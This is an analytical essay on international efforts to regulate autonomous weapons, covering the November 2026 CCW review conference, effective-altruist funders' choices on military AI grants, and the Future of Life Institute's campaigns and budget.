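The totals have hardly changed, but the list of states voting against has. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In October 2026 the United States and Israel joined them, and China abstained. Most of the companies that could build AGI are in the United States and China. The 163 votes are therefore good evidence of what governments in general think of autonomous weapons, but they provide very little evidence about whether the states that matter most for AGI would accept limits.

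### The November 2026 conference

The CCW holds a review conference about every five years. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, so campaigners had high hopes for the conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November.

The conference never adopted its agenda or its rules of procedure. A year earlier, Reaching Critical Will (2025), the disarmament programme Acheson works for, had reported that nobody seemed to want to chair it. That was unsurprising, since some states had blocked substantive work at earlier meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure.

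The most detailed account of the final document (CCW/CONF.VII/11) is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese newspaper article that compares what states proposed with what they adopted.

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
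| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

A protocol is a binding addition to the convention, such as the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. The American delegation argued that states could revise a non-binding document as the technology changed and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states wanted to settle the remaining disagreements by negotiating and saw no use in another round of discussion.

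Most governments seem to have been closer to the seven. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states in favour of binding rules at 98.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how this majority lost. (Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, and much of what follows took place behind closed doors.) By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposed protocol was in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", although few delegates seemed to know what that was. During the night the supporters of a treaty made one concession after another. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol",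 and then that presumption was removed too.

Under the text at about two in the morning, the group was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of these words. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the references to prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The new mandate is an advance because the group must now write an instrument rather than just the elements of one, though the word "elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate. The group must also recommend to the 2028 meeting whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. But any state that opposes binding rules can block that recommendation. Even if a protocol is adopted, it will bind only the states that join.

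Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result of the talks a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might have fallen short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The final document does not name the states that objected, but CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak wording to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

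The conference endorsed the elements that the expert group had agreed in September. Under these, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, area and duration of use, and make sure people can switch them off where feasible. States should also take precautions against biased AI models and automation bias, and responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. The elements contain no new ban. The ICRC pointed out that they leave out a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, even though it had wide support. That omission matters for Aguirre's argument because unpredictability is the main thing these weapons have in common with AGI.

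### What does slow progress show?

A supporter of the argument can say that slow progress proves states needed the practice. They took twelve years to agree on what an autonomous weapon is and on some basic precautions. If they had begun with AGI, they might have had to agree much faster, with far more at stake. Some of what they have worked out, such as the need for an off switch and the rule that people stay responsible, would also belong in an AGI agreement.

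This reading fits almost any outcome, since a quick treaty would have shown that the practice worked and a slow one shows that states need more of it. To be convincing, it needs evidence that states are getting better at restraint, and there are few signs of that. The last night of talks in 2026 went much like the last night in 2019. Each state applies the measures described by 日本時事新聞 to its own forces, and none would let a government check on a rival, which is the ability an AGI agreement would need most. The talks haven't built much of an institution either. The conference gave the convention's support unit one more full-time employee and estimated the cost of ten days of meetings at $348,700.

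There is stronger evidence that the method is failing. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the draft rose from 42 to more than 70, and a large majority supported binding rules in November. This still did not produce a mandate to negotiate, because a single refusal was enough to block it. Practice does not help much if the state blocking the proposal already understands it and opposes it.

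Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold thinks they now must. Campaigners did this successfully with landmines, after the convention failed to ban them in 1996, and later with cluster munitions. The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote. Such a treaty might protect a lot of people from small drones, but it would almost certainly begin without the United States and Russia, and perhaps without China. It would therefore set the weakest precedent for governing AGI, even though this method is the most likely to produce a treaty.

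A treaty on autonomous weapons may also be a poor model for one on AGI. An agreement on AGI might need only two governments and a few companies at first, while the CCW has 128 member states. Verification would differ too, because a drone can become autonomous through a software update that no inspector would see, whereas training the largest AI models takes data centres that are hard to hide. A government usually expects to control the autonomous drones it builds, so it would give up something useful by joining a treaty, but it would have a selfish reason not to build an AGI that it expected to lose control of.

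On all three points the weapons look harder to govern than AGI, which undermines the idea that they are the easiest place to practise. But the prize for winning a race to AGI could be much larger, and powerful companies already depend on that race, so it isn't obvious which problem is harder overall. Anyone who dismisses the failures in Geneva because drones are so unlike AGI should also expect a success there to do little for AGI governance.

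The agreement on military AI that best fits Aguirre's argument was made outside the CCW, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was one sentence long and had no means of enforcement, but it came from the two countries that matter most for AGI and covered a subject on which neither would lightly accept limits. A donor who wants practice for governing AGI would probably do better to build on that agreement, with rules for incidents between autonomous ships or ways to verify human control, than to fund a broad treaty that the great powers will not sign. The case for the broad treaty has to rest mainly on protecting people from the weapons.

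## Which military AI work did effective-altruist funders choose to support?

Effective-altruist funders paid for work on military AI, but they mostly chose research and diplomacy over the campaign for a ban. Founders Pledge explained this choice most fully in Christian Ruhl's (2022) report for its donors, *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*. Ruhl took autonomous weapons as seriously as Aguirre did, but he thought a legally binding ban was the wrong thing to fund.

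### Ruhl's case for the "boring" problems

Ruhl's report calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier", meaning they make other catastrophes more likely. Besides automation bias and a race that makes AGI less safe, Ruhl cites faster decisions in a crisis and accidents in complex systems, which can escalate between armed rivals.

These dangers can combine in ways that a ban on weapons that target people would not prevent. Suppose software on a warship mistakes a rival's exercise for the start of an attack. The officer on duty has a minute to decide and has seen the software get it right a hundred times, so he approves the response it recommends. The rival's automatic defences fire back before anyone in either capital knows what has happened.

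A diagram in the report separates "flashy" problems from "boring" but neglected ones. Drones that hunt people are flashy, whereas automation bias and strategic stability get little attention outside a small group of specialists. The distinction helps identify where money is short, but not which problems are worse, since a well-known danger can also be a large one.

Founders Pledge gives three reasons for calling the field neglected:

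- The largest organisations concentrate on humanitarian harm and leave the strategic risks to others.
- Few people study those risks, and they receive even less funding.
- The remedy that most advocates want, a formal treaty, is not the most tractable one.

The point about treaties concerns tractability. It makes the field more neglected only in that much of the existing effort goes into something unlikely to work. The shortage of researchers also limits what a donor can achieve quickly, because somebody has to train more of them first. But Ruhl did match scale with neglectedness properly, since he left out the budgets of groups that campaign on other issues.

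He recommended that donors concentrate on strategic risks, including the effects of autonomous systems on nuclear stability. He also wanted donors to work with the states most likely to build and use autonomous weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two governments, and to worry less about including everyone. A UN treaty fits this advice badly because it needs support from many governments that will never have such weapons, and its supporters mostly want to protect civilians.

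His doubts about a ban have held up well, as the November 2026 conference did not even agree to negotiate one. A year earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons before 2031. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, also thinks bans are unlikely, according to a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez. He puts more hope in "circuit breakers", which would interrupt a runaway clash as stock exchanges suspend trading during a crash.

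Campaigners can reply that a treaty doesn't need every great power. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in August that states would have another procedural option if the conference failed to reach consensus. But a treaty without the great powers would do little about a clash between the American and Chinese fleets, the kind of danger Ruhl wanted donors to work on.

### Confidence-building measures

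Ruhl preferred confidence-building measures, which are steps that rival states take to avoid fighting by mistake. These measures usually let each side keep its weapons. Examples include direct phone lines between leaders, advance notice of missile tests, and invitations to watch each other's military exercises.

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea shows how such a measure works. American and Soviet warships used to shadow one another so closely that they sometimes collided, and crews practised attacks on the other side's ships. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear, announce dangerous manoeuvres with agreed signals and stop simulating attacks. Officers from the two navies also met every year to discuss whatever had gone wrong. Serious incidents became rarer, though neither navy gave up any ships.

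Rival navies could adopt similar rules for autonomous patrol boats. The boats might broadcast a signal identifying them as uncrewed and keep a fixed distance from foreign ships. Each navy could also have an officer on call to explain a malfunction. An explanation would matter most in a crisis like the one in *Human vs. Machine*, where an American weapon misfires and kills members of a Chinese militia.

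The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had studied such measures for military AI before Ruhl wrote. CNAS (2021) suggested standards for sharing information and giving notice about AI systems, but warned that these were not a panacea. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, also favours them. UNIDIR (2023) argues that the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons can't address every risk from military AI, whatever agreement they produce. It also rightly calls a blanket ban on AI technologies unrealistic, though a treaty on autonomous weapons would not be one.

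Founders Pledge says confidence-building measures have a track record of regulating militarily useful technologies, and the agreement on incidents at sea supports that claim. AI is a harder case because a captain can see whether a rival's destroyer keeps its distance but can't see how a drone's software will select targets.

These measures also need cooperation from governments that resist a treaty. By September 2024 neither China nor Russia had endorsed the American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, according to Carnegie Council (2024). China had also declined to endorse that year's "Blueprint for Action", and Israel had endorsed none of these initiatives, although they were all voluntary. The United States has since lost interest in restraint too, and a 2025 national security strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have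 Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

Measures that governments have already agreed on can also fail in a crisis. The further reading in Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* includes an explainer on why the crisis hotline between Washington and Beijing doesn't work.

Confidence-building measures still seem more achievable than a ban that includes the great powers, mainly because two governments can adopt them without waiting for others. But they do nothing for people whom autonomous weapons kill on purpose, such as a minority whose own government hunts it with drones.

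### What Founders Pledge paid for

Founders Pledge followed the report most closely, granting $1.86 million to launch the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* explains that the lab will work on several of the report's proposals, including confidence-building measures and the risks of using AI in nuclear command. The lab's researchers had already worked on these subjects with the State Department and UNIDIR. Founders Pledge also hoped that the lab's alumni would take jobs in government and technology companies, which would ease the shortage of people. Ruhl joined the lab's advisory board to help keep it true to its mission, which gave Founders Pledge some influence over the work but also made it less impartial in judging the results.

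It then put a lot of its effort into "Track II" diplomacy, in which retired officials and experts from rival countries meet unofficially. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists $100,000 for a US-China dialogue on AI organised by the Brookings Institution and $200,000 for one on nuclear weapons run by Pacific Forum.

Its main argument for these meetings is that governments often mistake defensive preparations for offensive ones. Soviet officials, for instance, apparently expanded their secret biological weapons programme because they suspected the United States had only pretended to give up its own. Regular contact between experts might have made the American promise more believable. Meetings also let each side learn what the other means by a word. Founders Pledge credits the Brookings dialogue with helping Americans and Chinese develop a common understanding of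 "autonomy", a term the diplomats in Geneva struggled over for years.

The grants are small because they support a small field. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropists spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on backchannel diplomacy involving the United States. Another $100,000 would increase that by 2.5% to 10%, so these grants rate very highly on neglectedness.

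It is much harder to say what the grants achieved. In Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, which revisits Ruhl's report four years later, research director Matt Lerner takes pride in having funded US-China dialogues on AI that preceded the statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. The timing is consistent with the dialogues having helped, but the two presidents might easily have made the statement anyway. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and American and Chinese officials had held their own talks on AI in May 2024. Still, the grants were so small that even a modest contribution to the statement would probably justify them.

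Founders Pledge's later grants have moved further from autonomous weapons.

| Period | Amount | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| After the 2022 report | $1.86 million to the Berkeley lab | Military technology, including AI in nuclear command |
| 2025 | $1.68 million in ten grants | Diplomacy on nuclear weapons and advanced AI, ending a nuclear war |
| First half of 2026 | Over $1 million in five grants | Testing and governing advanced AI |
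| October 2026 | $250,000 in three grants | AI and nuclear risk, conflict in space |

The table covers the Berkeley grant and the recent work of its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, and leaves out the earlier dialogue grants.

None of the ten grants in 2025 was mainly about autonomous weapons, and none paid for a campaign to ban them. The largest, $400,000, went to research on how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun. Pacific Forum received $250,000 for a dialogue on nuclear weapons between Americans, Russians and Chinese. CNAS received the same amount for talks on advanced AI with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make much of the equipment that AI depends on. The grant closest to Ruhl's original subject was probably $100,000 to teach arms-control negotiators about AI.

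The fund ended that year with about $7.5 million after strong donations in its last months, so its next grants are a good guide to its priorities. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants. The largest gave FAR.AI $500,000 to test whether AI models manipulate people. The grants concern risks from advanced AI in general, and none is for military AI.

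Effective-altruist funders supported military AI work again in October 2026, when Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* granted $100,000 for dialogues on AI and nuclear risk with the Berkeley lab and UNIDIR. The money pays for annual meetings, working groups in Geneva and tabletop exercises, which should produce recommendations for the UN. The dialogues continue a process that began in April 2026, when more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies met at Asilomar in California.

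Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, explain the thinking behind the Asilomar process. They argue that AI is hard to limit by traditional treaty, which covers things states can define and count, because its most important effects come from changing other systems, such as those that warn of a missile attack. They also worry that nuclear and biological risks are overlooked in broader discussions of subjects such as military autonomy. One of the principles that came out of the meeting requires "meaningful human control" over the use of nuclear weapons, whereas the campaigners demand it for every use of force.

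Founders Pledge has kept most of Ruhl's advice. It still lists confidence-building measures for military AI among the things it funds and still favours talks between a few powerful states. But it now mostly funds work on nuclear weapons and AGI, and autonomous weapons have become a minor concern.

Lerner is nevertheless more alarmed about the weapons themselves than Founders Pledge was in 2022. He admits that, according to the forecasting question Ruhl had cited, no autonomous assassination happened before 2025. But he thinks Ukraine's drones, which can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, are close to Aguirre's figure of $400 per death. (People still pilot most of these drones, so the figure is weak evidence of what autonomous killing would cost.) He seems most worried that cheap automated killing will spread beyond the battlefield, and cites a Metaculus forecast of a 75% chance that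 "slaughterbots" will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035.

Dialogues about nuclear command do very little to prevent small drones from killing 50 people. Founders Pledge could answer that 50 deaths are terrible but far fewer than a nuclear war would cause, and that its money is better spent on the larger danger. That position is consistent, but it means that even a funder that takes autonomous weapons seriously has left the danger from small drones largely to humanitarian groups.

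### Open Philanthropy's grants

Before Ruhl published his report, Open Philanthropy had made a grant similar to the ones he recommended. In September 2021, it recommended $101,187 over 18 months for a working group at CNAS, according to *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. The group would bring together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to investigate confidence-building measures for military AI.

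At a CNAS panel (2021), Scharre said that the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a funder outside effective altruism, had paid for the think tank's earlier report on these measures. Effective altruists therefore helped continue work that others had started.

Open Philanthropy gave far more to Georgetown University, recommending $55 million over five years in January 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises American policymakers. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* reported that Open Philanthropy had by then given over $110 million to work on AI risk, so this grant was about half the total. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, told the magazine it was unclear how much difference the money could make, the same reservation Karnofsky had expressed in 2016.

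Some of the reasons for founding CSET closely resemble Ruhl's. In Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the staff worry that national security officials care too much about having better technology than their rivals. They argue that better technology does not prevent accidents, and that it can create arms races or tempt a state to strike first while it still can. They took this argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* records that they had separately given CNAS $400,352 so that Danzig could spread the report's ideas among officials.

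But CSET's work goes well beyond weapons. It covers AI, computing and potentially other technologies, and CSET trains people for government jobs. Open Philanthropy also feared that drawing attention to AI and security might lead governments to do harm by regulating too early, whereas a campaign for a treaty urges them to regulate.

It would be misleading to count all or none of CSET's money as spending on military AI. Open Philanthropy gave the centre another $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* shows a further $38.9 million, bringing the total to about $102 million. That is roughly a thousand times the grant for the CNAS working group, so if CSET spent 1% of it on the dangers of military AI, that would be about $1 million, or ten times the working group's grant.

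### Does stigma change what armies do?

The campaigners hope not only to limit a few governments by law but also to make autonomous weapons shameful, so that even states outside a treaty hesitate to use them. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* of 2018 says that "stigmatizing" an arms race in these weapons should be a high priority.

Open Philanthropy had considered a similar strategy for nuclear weapons in 2016, when it gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000 in general support. It had already contributed to the institute's 2015 research grants. The institute's plans included a campaign to persuade universities and cities not to invest in companies that make new nuclear weapons. The institute expected to spend about half of the campaign's $100,000 budget on identifying the companies and most of the rest on student organisers.

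Open Philanthropy's staff guessed that there was "only a weak link" between a successful divestment campaign and broader attitudes to nuclear policy. They still saw a case for the campaign because few groups were working on the subject and a small success might lead to larger ones.

The grant page shows that Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to know how public disapproval would turn into policy, and were not satisfied with the answer for nuclear weapons. They also thought the institute might be less effective outside AI, the field where it had its best contacts and most of its credibility. That concern favours a campaign on autonomous weapons. The page is not about autonomous weapons, though, so it doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy chose not to fund a particular campaign against them.

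Humanitarian groups answer such doubts by pointing to earlier bans. *UN Treaty on Nuclear Weapons*, a 2017 podcast, mentions the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions before discussing autonomous weapons. Landmines are the campaigners' best example. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty, and its members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The number of countries producing anti-personnel mines fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from around 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013.

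The treaty also seems to have affected countries that never joined. The United States stayed out, but it hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades after 1991. The campaigners use "stigma" to describe this kind of restraint, which no law required.

Campaigners against cluster munitions pressed banks and pension funds to divest from the companies that made them. Singapore's ST Engineering said in 2015 that it had stopped making them, and the American company Textron announced the same in 2016, though neither country had joined the 2008 treaty. Textron had also lost orders and found it hard to get government approval for sales abroad, so investors were not the only influence. But these cases suggest that Open Philanthropy was too pessimistic if it thought such campaigns could rarely affect the supply of a weapon.

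War has since undone some of this progress. Mine casualties rose above 6,000 a year again, largely because of fighting in countries such as Syria, Ukraine and Myanmar. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions on a huge scale in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and that year it and four other countries began to leave the mine ban treaty. These governments knew the weapons carried a stigma but decided that their need for them outweighed it.

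The effect of stigma is also hard to separate from that of military usefulness. Many armies had little need for landmines after the Cold War, so some might have given them up without a campaign. Nuclear weapons are much more useful militarily, and none of the nine states that have them has joined the 2017 treaty banning them. This supports Open Philanthropy's doubts about the Future of Life Institute's campaign.

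Autonomous weapons probably fall somewhere in between. Armies already want them because they can operate despite jamming, and a determined state could build small drones even if campaigners shamed a few manufacturers. Stigma could still discourage exports or make armies less willing to use weapons that target people.

It might also affect the companies whose software the weapons need. Lerner traces the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon to the company's policy against letting AI kill without a person involved. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company can evidently refuse such work, but a government that wants the weapons can penalize it for refusing and look for another supplier.

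## What did the Future of Life Institute do about autonomous weapons, and did its effort fade?

The Future of Life Institute ran the kind of public campaign against autonomous weapons that Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge chose not to fund. It began campaigning in 2015, when its total spending was less than $2 million a year, and it was still pressing for a treaty in the autumn of 2026. The common claim that its support for this work faded is about half right. The institute almost certainly does more about autonomous weapons today than it did when it was best known for them, but its other work on AI has grown so much faster that weapons now take up a small part of its budget and publicity.

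### Letters, a film and a pledge

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presented it at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reports thousands of signatories, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and senior researchers at Facebook and Microsoft. The signatories argued that most AI researchers did not want to build such weapons, just as most chemists and biologists did not want to build chemical or biological ones.

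The same newsletter announced about $7 million in grants for 37 teams working on AI safety. Musk provided most of the money, and Open Philanthropy gave $1.186 million, about a sixth of the total. Three of the institute's co-founders were on the programme at effective altruism conferences that August. At this stage, people could campaign against autonomous weapons and still belong to the movement that worried about AGI.

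Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, received one of the 37 grants. She studied meaningful human control with Article 36, the British disarmament group that had introduced the phrase into the debate. Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 tried to work out what the phrase would require in practice:

- The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The person using it needs accurate information about what it will do and where.
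- Somebody has to be able to intervene in time.
- Somebody has to answer for the result.

Six years before its grant to CNAS, Open Philanthropy therefore contributed to a fund that supported work on autonomous weapons. The contribution is weak evidence of its priorities, because the fund was mainly for technical research and the institute ran the competition.

A second letter followed in August 2017. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) reports that it came from the founders and chief executives of nearly 100 companies in 26 countries. Musk signed again, as did Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. The expert group in Geneva was due to hold its first meeting that week, but the UN had cancelled it because several states had not paid their dues.

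The group finally met in November 2017, and the institute used the occasion to release *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film made with Russell. In it, an executive shows an audience a drone that fits in his hand. The drone recognises a face, flies at it and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Aguirre later tried to estimate the cost of this weapon.

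In a press release from the same week, the Future of Life Institute (2017) said that more than 70 countries were in Geneva to "continue negotiations of what could become an historic international treaty". That was far too hopeful, since states still had not agreed to negotiate a treaty nine years later.

In the 2018 pledge, companies and researchers promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons themselves. The earlier letters had been appeals for governments to act.

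The institute did all this cheaply. It spent between $1.7 million and $3 million a year from 2015 to 2018, according to *Future Of Life Institute*, ProPublica's summary of its tax filings. Most of that probably went on research grants. The institute reported no salaries before 2021, though it may have paid people as contractors.

### From publicity to diplomacy

If the work on autonomous weapons ever faded in absolute terms, it was probably in 2019 and 2020, when the institute's total spending fell to $1.3 million and then to $469,000. It still had about $2.4 million in net assets at the end of 2020, so it had not run out of money. Spending most likely fell because the early research grants had ended. Aguirre published his defence of the weapons work on the EA Forum in 2020, when the institute was at its smallest since 2014.

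In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the institute rich. It received $670.5 million in contributions that year, according to ProPublica, up from $482,000 the year before. The institute released a sequel to *Slaughterbots* shortly before the CCW review conference that December. It also began building up a paid staff, including someone to work on autonomous weapons full time.

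The Future of Life Institute chose Anna Hehir, who had spent six years working for the Australian foreign ministry and had also worked at the UN's disarmament office. Its staff profile, *Anna Hehir*, gives her title as Program Manager for Autonomous Weapons Systems. After hiring her, the institute spent less effort on collecting scientists' signatures and more on helping governments that already wanted a treaty.

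The first big result came in 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report*, its staff "intensively advised and supported" Costa Rica's government in organising a regional conference on autonomous weapons, which produced a common Latin American position in favour of a treaty. The institute says that conference led to others in Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria. Some of those governments might well have held one anyway, so this claim is hard to check. But regional meetings were a sensible response to the deadlock in Geneva, because no single state could veto their conclusions.

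The institute attended two of the later conferences in April 2024. In Freetown, Sierra Leone, the members of the West African bloc ECOWAS agreed on a common position in support of a treaty. They discussed problems that particularly affect their region, such as armed groups in the Sahel acquiring the weapons, and AI trained on biased data. The Vienna conference was much larger, with more than 1,000 participants and representatives from 144 states. Delegates there discussed genocide and the collapse of deterrence. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* suggests that they could discuss these dangers more frankly outside the CCW.

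In 2024 the Future of Life Institute also wrote the *AWS Guide for Diplomats*, which recommends a two-tier treaty. States would prohibit weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and would limit where and for how long they could use other autonomous weapons. The guide also answers a common excuse for delay, that states must agree on a definition before they can negotiate, by pointing out that negotiations on the cluster munitions treaty began before there was an agreed definition of a cluster munition.

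In September 2026, seven weeks before the CCW's review conference, the Future of Life Institute cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross, the UN human rights office and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating a binding instrument in November, according to the institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

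The institute told its supporters in an annual report that its efforts on autonomous weapons had "expanded significantly in 2024". Organisations have an incentive to describe their work that way, but there is some support for the claim. The 2023 report has a single paragraph on the subject, while the 2024 report has a separate section covering two conferences and a new publication. But the institute had helped to design the earlier Costa Rican conference, and it says only that it "participated in" the two in 2024. It was clearly active in both years, but it is less clear that it did much more in 2024.

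### Where the money comes from

Knowing who funds the institute would help show whether its funding declined, but its published figures are confusing on this point. Its 2024 annual report lists that year's income as about $85,000, while its tax filing lists $21.3 million.

Both figures are accurate, but they count different things. Siviq, a website that republishes tax data, breaks the larger one down:

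| Source of income, 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Related organisations | $21,050,000 |
| All other donors | $86,620 |
| Investments and currency gains | $136,761 |
| Total | $21,273,381 |

The $85,000 evidently refers to the second row. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes it as income "from individual and new donors", but the annual report omits that qualification.

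The $21 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, a separate organisation that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also leads. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*, an entry in a directory of funders, lists a grant to the institute of $21,050,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* record the same amount as a gift of investments. The institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that Lightcone gave it $45.2 million that year, while all other donors together gave less than $37,000.

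Lightcone's money very probably comes from Buterin's gift. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute made $372.7 million in grants, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*, and its net assets fell from $537 million to under $12 million. Much of the grant money must have gone to sister organisations, since the institute now describes what it gets back as an endowment.

So the institute has hardly any donors who could have withdrawn their support for work on autonomous weapons. Its spending also rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. Neither year's accounts list spending on autonomous weapons separately, and the institute's own figures do not establish how much went to that work.

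### What share goes to autonomous weapons?

The institute's work on autonomous weapons falls under policy, so its policy spending gives a rough upper limit on the work's cost. In 2024 it spent $5.3 million on policy (31% of its total spending) according to its annual report, or $3 million (18%) according to its tax filing, which divides the same total differently. But that money also covered work on the European Union's AI Act, a Californian bill on AI safety, a campaign against deepfakes and much else, so the share for autonomous weapons must have been far smaller.

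A cruder method is to count people. The 2024 annual report names 22 staff, one of whom, Hehir, has a title that refers to military AI. By February 2026 the institute had at least 35 full-time staff, and she was still the person in charge of the subject. If every member of staff accounts for an equal part of what the institute spends on its own activities, one person's part looks like this:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
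|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $17.4 million | $46.2 million |
| Spending other than grants | $10.1 million | $19.5 million |
| Staff | 22 | 35 |
| Spending per member of staff | $461,000 | $556,000 |
| As a share of total spending | 2.6% | 1.2% |

These numbers are illustrative. The 2025 figure relies on a staff count from early 2026, and the estimate leaves out help from colleagues. It also assumes that advertising benefited every subject equally, which probably makes the 2025 figure too high. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, who led the institute's work on AI and national security in 2024, may also have spent some of his time on autonomous weapons. Counting him in both years would double the shares but leave the pattern unchanged. On any reasonable version of this estimate, the dollar amount holds steady or rises while the share falls by about half.

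Grants could change the estimate, because the institute gives away so much. Its highlights for 2024 include one grant that touches on autonomous weapons, $1.5 million over 18 months to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The project covers AI's effects on nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, cyber security, and "autonomy and lethality". The institute paid $750,000 of the grant in 2024. If a quarter of that went to autonomy and lethality, it would add about $190,000 to the estimate for 2024 and raise the share to 3.7%.

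That money paid for research and advice to policymakers, not for a treaty campaign. Siviq's list of the institute's American grants for 2024 includes $619,861 for research into the consequences of nuclear war and $169,000 for conserving biodiversity, but none to a group campaigning for a treaty. The tax data list another $1 million in foreign grants only by region, so a campaign group abroad could be among the recipients. The institute also gave The Elders $294,160 for a project on far-sighted leadership. The grant wasn't for work on autonomous weapons, but The Elders later cosponsored the forum in New York, so the institute may support the treaty partly through general partnerships.

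The biggest gap in this evidence is that the financial statements do not name the recipients of the much larger grants of 2025, which totaled $26.7 million. One grant of $1 million to a disarmament group would have nearly tripled the estimate for that year.

Spending is also a poor measure of diplomacy. According to its tax filing, the institute spent $12,753 on policy work in all of sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, presumably including the trip to Freetown. That excludes staff salaries, but taking part in a meeting where a whole region endorsed a treaty still cost very little. By comparison, the institute paid one contractor $1.45 million that year for research on making AI chips secure.

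### Who works on it now?

The institute reported no salaries in 2018 and had a payroll of $5 million in 2025. Its founders first ran the autonomous weapons campaigns alongside other projects, and the work later went to a specialist trained as a diplomat. Judged by staffing, the effort has grown since the years of *Slaughterbots* and the pledge. But it then seems to have stopped growing, while the rest of the staff expanded by more than half in about a year.

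Hehir's job has also become broader. She was Program Manager for Autonomous Weapons Systems, then Head of Military AI, and by April 2026 Head of Military AI Governance. The new titles suggest a promotion, but they also mean that she now covers systems that are not autonomous weapons.

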